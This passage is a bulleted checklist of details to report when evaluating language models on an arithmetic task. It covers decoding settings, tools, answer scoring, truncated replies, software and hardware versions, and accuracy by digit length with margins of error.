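- **Decoding:** the temperature, top-p, seed and number of samples, and whether the model accepted those settings or ignored them.
- **Working and tools:** the reasoning setting, the average number of tokens per reply, and which tools were available.
- **Scoring:** the rule for finding the answer, how it treats commas, spaces and minus signs, and the result of a check by hand.
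- **Cut-off replies:** the token limit and the share of replies that reached it, for each model.
- **Software and hardware:** the version of the evaluation program with its saved settings, the model version and test date, and, for open models, the number format, batch size and type of GPU.
- **Results:** accuracy by digit length with margins of error, a paired test for each main comparison, and every model's answer to every question.
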